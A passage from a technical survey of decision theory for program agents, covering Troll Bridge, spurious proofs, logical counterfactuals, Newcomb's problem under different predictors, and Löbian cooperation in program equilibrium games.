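All three repairs fail on Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem. An agent can stay put and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10 if the bridge holds. If the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In a simple logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. Mathematicians have strong reasons to think Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

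Suppose the agent writes its proofs in Peano arithmetic, follows the chicken rule for crossing, and crosses unless it can prove that crossing is bad. Suppose it also has a halting oracle, so it finds any proof that exists.

```
agent():
    if there is a proof that agent() does not return "cross":
        return "cross"
    if there is a proof of C:
        return "stay"
    return "cross"
```

Here C is the sentence "if agent() returns 'cross', then universe() = −10". The derivation resembles the one for the two bills.

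1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since C is provable, the agent would have stayed if it had reached the second rule. It must have crossed under the chicken rule, so there is a proof that it doesn't cross.
3. But if such a proof exists, the code makes the agent cross, and arithmetic can prove that as well. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
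5. So if C is provable, C is true. Arithmetic can prove this from the code, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.
6. Arithmetic is in fact consistent, so the chicken rule doesn't fire. The agent finds the proof of C, stays, and gets 0.

The same argument fails at step 4 when applied to the two bills. If the agent took the ten under the chicken rule, arithmetic would be inconsistent, but the universe would still pay 10. In Troll Bridge, the payoff does depend on whether arithmetic is inconsistent, which is the case the chicken rule relies on. Reordering the proof search doesn't help, because arithmetic contains no proof that crossing yields 10. The halting oracle doesn't help either, because the agent didn't overlook a proof.

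The agent is right to expect an explosion if it crosses, but only because its own code makes it refuse to cross unless arithmetic is inconsistent. An observer who knew the code and saw the agent cross should expect an explosion too. The one-line program `return "cross"`, which crosses in every case, gets 10.

The troll is artificial, since nothing in nature checks whether arithmetic is consistent, but the reasoning is the same as in the cosmic-ray example. The agent treats an unusual action as a sign that it is broken, and avoids the action because broken agents do badly. It needs a way to suppose that it crosses while still assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

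### Supposing that a program gives a different output

The output of a deterministic program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 7 and 5. If `agent()` returns 5, then "agent() returns 10" contradicts arithmetic. A statement about what would follow if it returned 10 is a logical counterfactual. A useful theory of logical counterfactuals would have to let us suppose that `agent()` returns 10 without letting every conclusion follow. It would also have to determine which facts change along with the output, such as the action of an exact copy in another room, and which stay the same, such as the consistency of arithmetic.

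Ordinary logic fails immediately. Suppose that `agent()` returns 10. Running the code shows that it returns 5, so 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, and from there one can prove that the payoff is any number. The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help either. It counts "if A had happened, B would have happened" as true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. As *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* explains, if A is impossible there are no such worlds, and the statement is trivially true whatever B is. It would then be true both that the agent would get 10 for taking the ten and that it would get 0.

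Causal decision theory can avoid this problem by supposing that the program returns 5 but a fault in the robot's arm makes the robot pick up the ten, which is possible. Functional decision theory (FDT) can't use this solution, because it supposes that the function itself returns something other than its actual output wherever it is computed, which is logically impossible. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an earlier presentation of FDT, acknowledges that a full specification would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

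Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2026), argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that no such theory is possible. Taylor defines a computational logical counterfactual as a false supposition that a program stops, runs forever or returns some value. Taylor assumes a consistent mathematical theory that can prove the output of any program that stops. Such a theory refutes every false supposition about the output of an agent that stops. Taylor concludes that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, and that FDT, which needs them, is ill-defined and can't be adequately formalized. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that the problem was open, but in one passage they called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Taylor holds that it is philosophical, and that looking for a better method is a mistake because the question has no answer.

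One reply is that an agent doesn't know its output while it is still deciding. *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes, roughly, that an agent may use a supposition as long as it doesn't know that the supposition is false. This criterion fits real programs, which have to compare their options before they have finished computing. It also fits the idea in the title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion of FDT. If a good decision makes the bad outcomes impossible, it isn't a problem that the rejected options turn out to be contradictory afterwards. But the criterion isn't sufficient, because in Troll Bridge it allows the agent to suppose that it crosses, since arithmetic can't prove that it doesn't, and the agent still draws the wrong conclusion from that supposition.

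Another reply is to leave the agent out of the model. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with a fable. A delivery robot in the asteroid belt launches a pizza on a route that takes an hour. The customer sues, and shows with a trajectory simulation that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot answers that a realistic simulation would include the robot itself, whose programming made the short route impossible. The judge accepts the customer's simulation because every delivery robot plans with one like it. Robots that try the more complete simulation run out of memory, because each simulated robot starts a simulation of its own.

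This seems the strongest answer for ordinary choices. "The short route takes 15 minutes" is a claim about a model's output for a certain input, and it doesn't require an impossible world. The same approach solves the choice between the bills, since a model with an open slot for the agent's output gives 5 for one input and 10 for the other. It also solves Troll Bridge if the builder puts the consistency of arithmetic outside the slot. But the builder has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the model needs a second slot. If it contains a program that merely resembles the agent, it isn't clear whether the model needs one. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about decision problems in general. Someone who can imagine different agents in the same problem has already done most of the work by dividing the world into an agent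 and everything else.

A third option is to change the logic. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* notes that FDT has no axiomatic system yet, but speculates that FDT's scope may be limited enough for one to succeed if it strictly separates the mathematics inside the alternative model from the mathematics that is actually true. Even if this works, it would only stop contradictions from spreading, and someone would still have to specify what depends on what.

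Taylor's objection is convincing against FDT as a general procedure that a builder could apply to any source code, because no theory can keep all of arithmetic and also change a program's output. The objection is less convincing against particular uses of FDT, such as a game between exact copies, where the builder can mark by hand every place the function appears. The builder, unlike the agent, can actually replace the agent with a different program, so the builder can compare designs by running them without supposing anything contradictory.

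### What an operator would see

| Failure | Symptom | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty about its own choice | Errors or placeholder values for options the agent never takes | Log the probability of each option before the agent chooses |
| Defiance of its own forecast | The self-forecast keeps flipping or is always wrong | Supply each possible forecast and check whether any comes true |
| Spurious proof | The agent steadily takes the worse option and has a valid proof to justify it | Change the time limit, and force the agent to take the other option |
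| Dependence on proof order | The choice changes although the environment's behavior hasn't | Rewrite the environment's code without changing what it does |
| Troll Bridge | The agent avoids a good option because taking it would be a sign of a fault | Replace the agent with a program that always takes the option |
| No account of logical dependence | The choice changes when a copy of the agent has different variable names | Compare choices across equivalent copies |

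Spurious proofs could be especially confusing during an upgrade. The agent with the two bills takes the ten if its search is too short to find the proof of S, and takes the five once the search is long enough. So a faster computer could make the agent perform worse, and an operator who checked its proof would find no mistake.

A programming error could let the prover falsely prove that the agent won't do something terrible, and the chicken rule would then make the agent do it. An operator should therefore remove dangerous actions from the list of options before the rule applies and, if the rule ever fires, treat that as evidence that the prover is faulty.

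Forcing an option is the most useful of these tests, because it compares the agent's forecast for a rejected option with what happens. The test can mislead if something else in the environment predicts the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a random experiment, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as a one-off. If the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and wouldn't hire the agent.

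## Choosing an action when another program has predicted it

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

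Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the expected payoffs are

one box: R × 1,000,000
both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

If R is 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

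Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If b is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000b and taking both is worth $1,000,000b + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever b is. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will want the agent to take both.

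So CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking only one, as does functional decision theory (FDT), provided the forecast depends on the same function as the choice. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one.

### What each theory gives up

CDT's defenders accept that agents who follow it usually leave with $1,000. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who say that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, the irrationality will be richly rewarded". On their view, the agent who took both boxes never had a chance at the million, and the agent who got the million could have had $1,000 more. Slezak replies that a choice so richly rewarded must be rational. He also argues that the problem has no right answer, because the agent is playing a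 Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. This conclusion seems too pessimistic for programs, since a builder can submit either program and see what it earns.

An EDT agent takes one box, but would take both if it could see into the opaque box, whatever it saw. The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends this by saying that looking changes the problem, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares, following FDT, would leave the $1,000 behind even if both boxes were transparent. FDT needs logical counterfactuals, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible.

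*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how the probabilities of the choice and the forecast depend on each other. This suggests looking at how the predictor works.

### Predicting from statistics

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a concrete example of a predictor. The predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, and it has data on how often people in each category take one box. Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one box for a random 14% of people in the larger category, it is right about 77% of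 both groups.

Predictions like these are probably feasible. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule applied afterwards to the same answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

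He argues for taking both boxes with a simpler case, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people do. Suppose participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who takes one box should then think it 80% likely that most people do the same and that the opaque box is full. EDT therefore recommends one box, but only because a person's own choice is evidence of what the majority does. Everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

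The same reasoning applies when there are many categories. Shared causes, such as upbringing, link the choice and the forecast, and choosing differently doesn't change those causes. If the agent also knows its category and what the predictor forecasts for that category, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so even under EDT it should take both boxes.

This is convincing for someone whose choice never enters the predictor's data. A builder also has to ask whose choices the data describe. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if a whole population followed it. If a company's agent is one among millions of unrelated agents, taking both boxes gains the company $1,000. But if the predictor learned from thousands of copies of the company's own agent, taking both boxes as a policy would eventually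 cost each copy nearly $1 million. Neal's conditions exclude this case because his participants choose only once and don't care what anyone else receives.

### Predicting from source code

A predictor that reads the agent's code can forecast its choice without other agents' records. The code causes both the forecast and the choice. The causal argument for taking both boxes still applies when the agent chooses, because the box is already full or empty. But the builder wrote the code before the predictor read it. If the predictor reads code reliably, a program that takes one box earns $1,000,000 and a program that takes both earns $1,000. A builder who follows CDT should therefore write a program that takes one box, and a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the predictor reads it should become such a program.

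Slezak criticizes the philosopher Simon Burgess for separating an early commitment to one box from the choice itself, since a good predictor would foresee a change of mind. In software, a line that records a commitment to one box is useless if a later line takes both, because the predictor can read both lines.

### Predicting by running a copy

Neal argues that a predictor could be right about people 99.99% of the time only by simulating their thoughts in detail. On his view of consciousness, the simulated person would be conscious too, and neither person could tell which one they were. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the real participant or the simulated one, and in either case wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box loses $1,000 if the agent is real, but puts $1,000,000 in the box if it is simulated. The expected gain is

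½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

CDT then recommends taking one box, because that choice may cause the box to be full. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend this idea to other problems with predictors. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with suitable beliefs about where it might be can follow CDT and still arrive at the policy that was best to adopt beforehand.

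The argument fails if the simulated agent doesn't care what the real one gets. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in a person, but whether a program is indifferent depends on how its builder defines the payoff. If the payoff is the balance of a particular bank account, both runs have a reason to fill the box. If the payoff is whatever the current run receives, the simulated run has no reason to fill it, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

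The agent must also be unable to tell the runs apart. If the clock or a missing network connection reveals the simulation, a CDT agent can take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and get $1,001,000. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent must therefore give it the same inputs as the real agent. Neal notes that this would be easy with an AI in an artificial environment, and would give a perfect prediction. He leaves open what the AI should choose.

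### Choosing at random

No predictor can foresee random bits that it has no access to. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability 0.51, and the predictor can read this number in the agent's code but can't see the bits. Its best forecast is that the agent will take one box, so it fills the opaque box. The agent then earns $1,000,490 on average, although the forecast is right only 51% of the time. If the agent tosses a fair coin, no forecast is right more than half the time, however long the predictor computes. A predictor can foresee pseudorandom bits if it can read the seed and has time to run the generator.

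The predictor can handle an agent that chooses at random by changing how it fills the box. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it expects a random choice, which Neal considers an unmotivated restriction. Aaronson's predictor fills the box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only that box. The agent then earns 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average, so always taking one box is best.

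An agent can earn slightly more by choosing at random when a predictor runs several copies of it. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three copies, each with its own random bits, and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one. Occasionally taking both boxes gives the real agent a small chance of an extra $1,000. The box stays empty only if at least two of the three copies take both, which is far less likely.

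If simulation costs money, the predictor may not always use it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) analyzes a game in which one player can pay to simulate another. If the first player always simulates, the second gains by being just trustworthy enough to be trusted. The first player can then save money by trusting without simulating, but that gives the second a reason to defect. In the only equilibrium, both players randomize.

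### An agent that works out the prediction first

Suppose the predictor can run for 1,000 steps and the agent for a million, and each has the other's source code. An agent that uses its extra steps in the obvious way loses the million-dollar prize.

1. The agent runs the predictor's code to the end and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It treats this as fixed. If the box is full, taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing.
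3. The agent takes both boxes in either case.
4. The predictor has no time to run the agent, but it can prove from the code that both results of the agent's calculation lead to the same choice.
5. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A one-line program that always takes one box would have earned $1,000,000. This is the "agent simulates predictor" problem, and the post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal version by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent, which has more computing power than the predictor, searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor searches only short proofs, but it uses the stronger axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, which imply that everything Peano arithmetic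 proves about whole numbers is true.

Peano arithmetic can prove the result of the predictor's limited search. If the box is full, the agent therefore finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof that it does, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the two programs swap proof systems. The agent now searches short proofs in ZFC, and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't work out the forecast by following the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the agent takes one. It then proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box and finds it full.

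A comment on the post suggests that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes. The agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have no reason to trust the predictor. But this defense doesn't help a builder who knows that the predictor is reliable.

The four possible rules for responding to a forecast have different payoffs here.

| Policy | Choice if the forecast is "one box" | Choice if the forecast is "both" | Correct forecast | Payoff |
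| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take one | One | One | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Both | Both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| Do as forecast | One | Both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Defy the forecast | Both | One | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The first three payoffs assume a correct forecast. An agent that does whatever is forecast is always predictable, but the predictor determines its payoff. An agent that does the opposite of the forecast is the contrarian program from the time-limited diagonal argument. Its payoff depends on what the predictor does when it can't find a correct forecast. The predictors in the formal version leave the box empty unless they find a proof that the agent takes one box, so an agent that defied them would earn nothing.

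### Choosing a policy before the prediction

The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a row of the table before computing the forecast. At that point, as far as the agent knows, the forecast still depends on which row it chooses. If the predictor can work out that choice, "always take one" earns $1,000,000.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) describes an agent that chooses its action in two stages. It first reasons briefly and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning later beliefs into an action. It then reasons for much longer and applies the rule. The predictor needs only enough time to reproduce the first stage. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only one box, the best policy is to take only one with a probability slightly above 95%.

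The agent has to choose its policy while it knows little, then follow it even after working out that the box is full and that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. If it chooses too early, its beliefs may be wildly wrong, but if it waits too long, it will already know the forecast. abramdemski gives no principled way to set the time and calls the method a dirty trick. The method also fails on Troll Bridge, where the agent eventually finds the argument against crossing, no matter how slowly the short stage grows.

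An agent that chooses its policy early can still refuse a predictor's demands. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of these is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1%. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when the disaster has happened. An agent that always pays gets it only when the disaster hasn't happened, which is 99% of the time, and loses money each time. The agent's policy doesn't change the probability of the disaster, so an agent that chooses its policy beforehand refuses to pay.

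### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that compares whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff under the least favorable hypothesis.

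In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts that choice with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always doing so earns $9 on average, while always taking both boxes earns $2. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned about the theoretical amount.

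This confirms that the program works but provides little evidence about learning. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for worst-case reasoning to handle. It succeeded because it scored policies and let the forecast depend on p. They also didn't run a CDT or EDT agent on the problem. They argue that CDT would take both boxes. They acknowledge that EDT would take one, but think it would do so for the wrong reason.

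An agent that learns from experience could easily adopt the wrong policy here. Suppose an agent with a fixed p records the average payoff of each action. The forecast depends on p, not on the agent's action in a given round, so the opaque box is full equally often for both actions. Taking both boxes therefore appears to pay $1 more, and the agent will lower p, which makes the opaque box empty more often. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and others that agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to policies that still look best once adopted, which excludes always taking one box.

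The experiments included Bayesian baselines on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown payoffs and nobody predicts its choices. In one test, the arms paid $1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but in "risky" worlds the better arm could also cost $1,000. Regret was the shortfall from the best policy for the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, as did a Bayesian agent that expected 99% of worlds to be risky. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent.

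When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

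## Letting two programs predict each other by proof or by simulation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players have something to gain, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the agent does. If both players are programs that read each other's code, each can base its move on a prediction of the other's. Game theorists call this a program game. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. If the programs are A and B, the moves are A(B) and B(A). The rules also have to cover programs that never stop, for example by counting them as defecting.

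A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium, since neither player can do better than defect against a program that always defects. Other equilibria have higher payoffs, because a player who changes their program may also change the other program's move.

In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations. A trading firm has less reason to publish its code, because its rivals would profit from knowing how it trades.

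### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares source code:

```
cliquebot(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to my own source code:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee described this solution in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

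Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a result that describes all the payoffs possible in equilibrium. He showed that programs that compare source code can sustain any payoffs that independent, possibly random moves could produce, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when everyone else tries to keep it low, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

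This includes very unequal agreements. Suppose Ann's program cooperates with probability 0.6 and Bob's always cooperates, but each defects unless the other player submits the agreed program. Ann gets 3.8 on average and Bob gets 1.8, but Bob would get at most 1 by changing his program. Ann could even lower her probability to 1/3, which would give her 4.33 and Bob 1. Reading source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that it is fair, and the players still have to agree on which programs to submit.

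Comparing source code is also brittle. An extra space makes two copies differ, as does writing the same rule in reverse, "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of each one in advance. Searching the opponent's code for words that suggest it will cooperate is worse. Many programs did this in one early tournament, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

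### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more flexible program asks what its opponent will do:

```
dupocbot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(dupocbot) = "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

The name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". LaVictoire and colleagues, who published the design in 2014, called it FairBot.

Two of these programs cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

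The proof, which Vladimir Slepnev found in 2012, uses Löb's theorem. It doesn't require the programs to be identical, so suppose the two versions are written differently. Let A be the sentence "version 1 cooperates with version 2", and B the sentence "version 2 cooperates with version 1".

1. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
2. Version 1 finds the proof of B and cooperates. Version 2 finds the proof of A and cooperates.
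3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how a finite argument can replace the endless series. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that states "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Arithmetic can then also prove that Ψ is provable, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This reasoning therefore proves Ψ, and both programs cooperate.

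Mutual defection would have been just as consistent, because without a proof of cooperation both programs would defect, and there would be no such proof to find. The programs end up making whichever move they try to prove, whether that is cooperation or defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") seems friendlier, but the same argument with the two moves exchanged shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that human organizations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could likewise begin to defect once they become more transparent, and advise organizations to adopt a rule like DupocBot's first.

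### Proofs of limited length

A real program must eventually stop searching, so DupocBot(k) searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. A very small k is useless because even the proof that a constant program returns its constant takes more than ten characters.

In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Let p[k] be a statement about programs with search limit k. Suppose the proof system can show, for all k above some value, that if p[k] has a proof of up to k characters, then p[k] is true. Then p[k] has such a proof once k is large enough. Two copies of DupocBot(k) therefore cooperate when k is large. They also cooperate if their limits differ, as long as both limits are large.

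The proof fits within the limit because it can include k written in digits, and the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of k. The argument also has to show that the system can check its own proofs without needing excessively long further proofs. Critch assumed that checking a proof of length ℓ takes a further proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a proof system based on Peano arithmetic and proved a weaker bound on that length, a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs far shorter than k.

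The theorem doesn't establish how large k has to be, and checking every possible string for a proof is hopelessly slow. Even with an alphabet of ten characters, there are 10^100 strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues answer that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But a programmer who puts that proof first has to anticipate the opponent to some extent, which makes the faster program less flexible.

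### Opponents that always cooperate

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DupocBot is unexploitable if its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. But it cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting.

LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a fault. They give the example of someone with a cold who wonders whether to go out and infect other people. The virus has so far "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but the patient owes it nothing. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, and defects against unconditional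 cooperators.

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second check. DupocBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. To prove that DupocBot defects, PrudentBot has to rule out such a proof. It can't do this without knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that the defector cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds its consistency as an axiom for this check.

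It is an open question whether this works with limited searches. LaVictoire and colleagues expected all their results to carry over with suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that limits both searches to k symbols. It can cooperate with itself or with DupocBot only if arithmetic can prove, in about n symbols, that no contradiction can be derived from it in n symbols or fewer. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. Giving the second search a higher limit might help, because when a limited search fails, there is always a finite proof that it failed.

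### Proving an "if"

CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") searches for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is trivial against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement are then the same, and only slightly harder against a copy with different spacing. CIMCIC is as unexploitable as DupocBot, and Critch and colleagues proved that the two cooperate with each other.

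DIMCID applies the same idea to defection. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues thought that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent when k is large:

1. "If DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is logically the same as "DIMCID defects or the opponent defects".
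2. Any proof that DIMCID defects is therefore, with one more step, a proof of the sentence that DIMCID is looking for.
3. So if it is provable that DIMCID defects, DIMCID defects.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that DIMCID defects.

The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The sentence is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate, as with the spurious proof about the ten-dollar bill. CIMCIC avoids this problem because it cooperates when it finds a proof. This makes the "if" part true, so the opponent must cooperate too. A builder whose program acts on a proof of "if I do X, then Y" should therefore make the program do X when it finds that proof.

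### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they meet, but couldn't prove it. Swapping cooperation and defection seems to turn each program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But the proof system may not treat the two moves alike. If it represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, swapping them could make a short proof longer or invalid.

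Duclaux and colleagues solved this by making the proof system symmetric. Their system has one symbol for each move and an axiom that one of these symbols is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols everywhere, including in the descriptions of programs, turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The result follows quickly:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects.
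2. Exchanging the two moves turns one search into the other, so with equal limits either both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. This is impossible because DupocBot is unexploitable.
4. So both fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, because each falls back on its default move. The proof applies only to proof systems with this symmetry, so in a less symmetric system the outcome could depend on how it represents the moves.

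Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. AI agents wrote most of it over about two months, and a reader needs to check only ten definitions to trust the results. Computer-checked proofs are especially useful here because the programs' searches would take far too long for anyone to run the programs and see what they do.

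With the formalization, they worked out the outcome for every pair in a set of eight programs: DupocBot, CupodBot, the two constant programs and four that run simple simulations. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the game has some equilibria with full cooperation, some with full defection, and one in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs become more common, every population ended in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to the open question about short consistency proofs, which affects the outcomes of two pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations ended in full cooperation.

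### When programs see only part of each other

Real programs may not be able to read each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always switch to a program that sends the same signal but makes any move they choose. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) lead to the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

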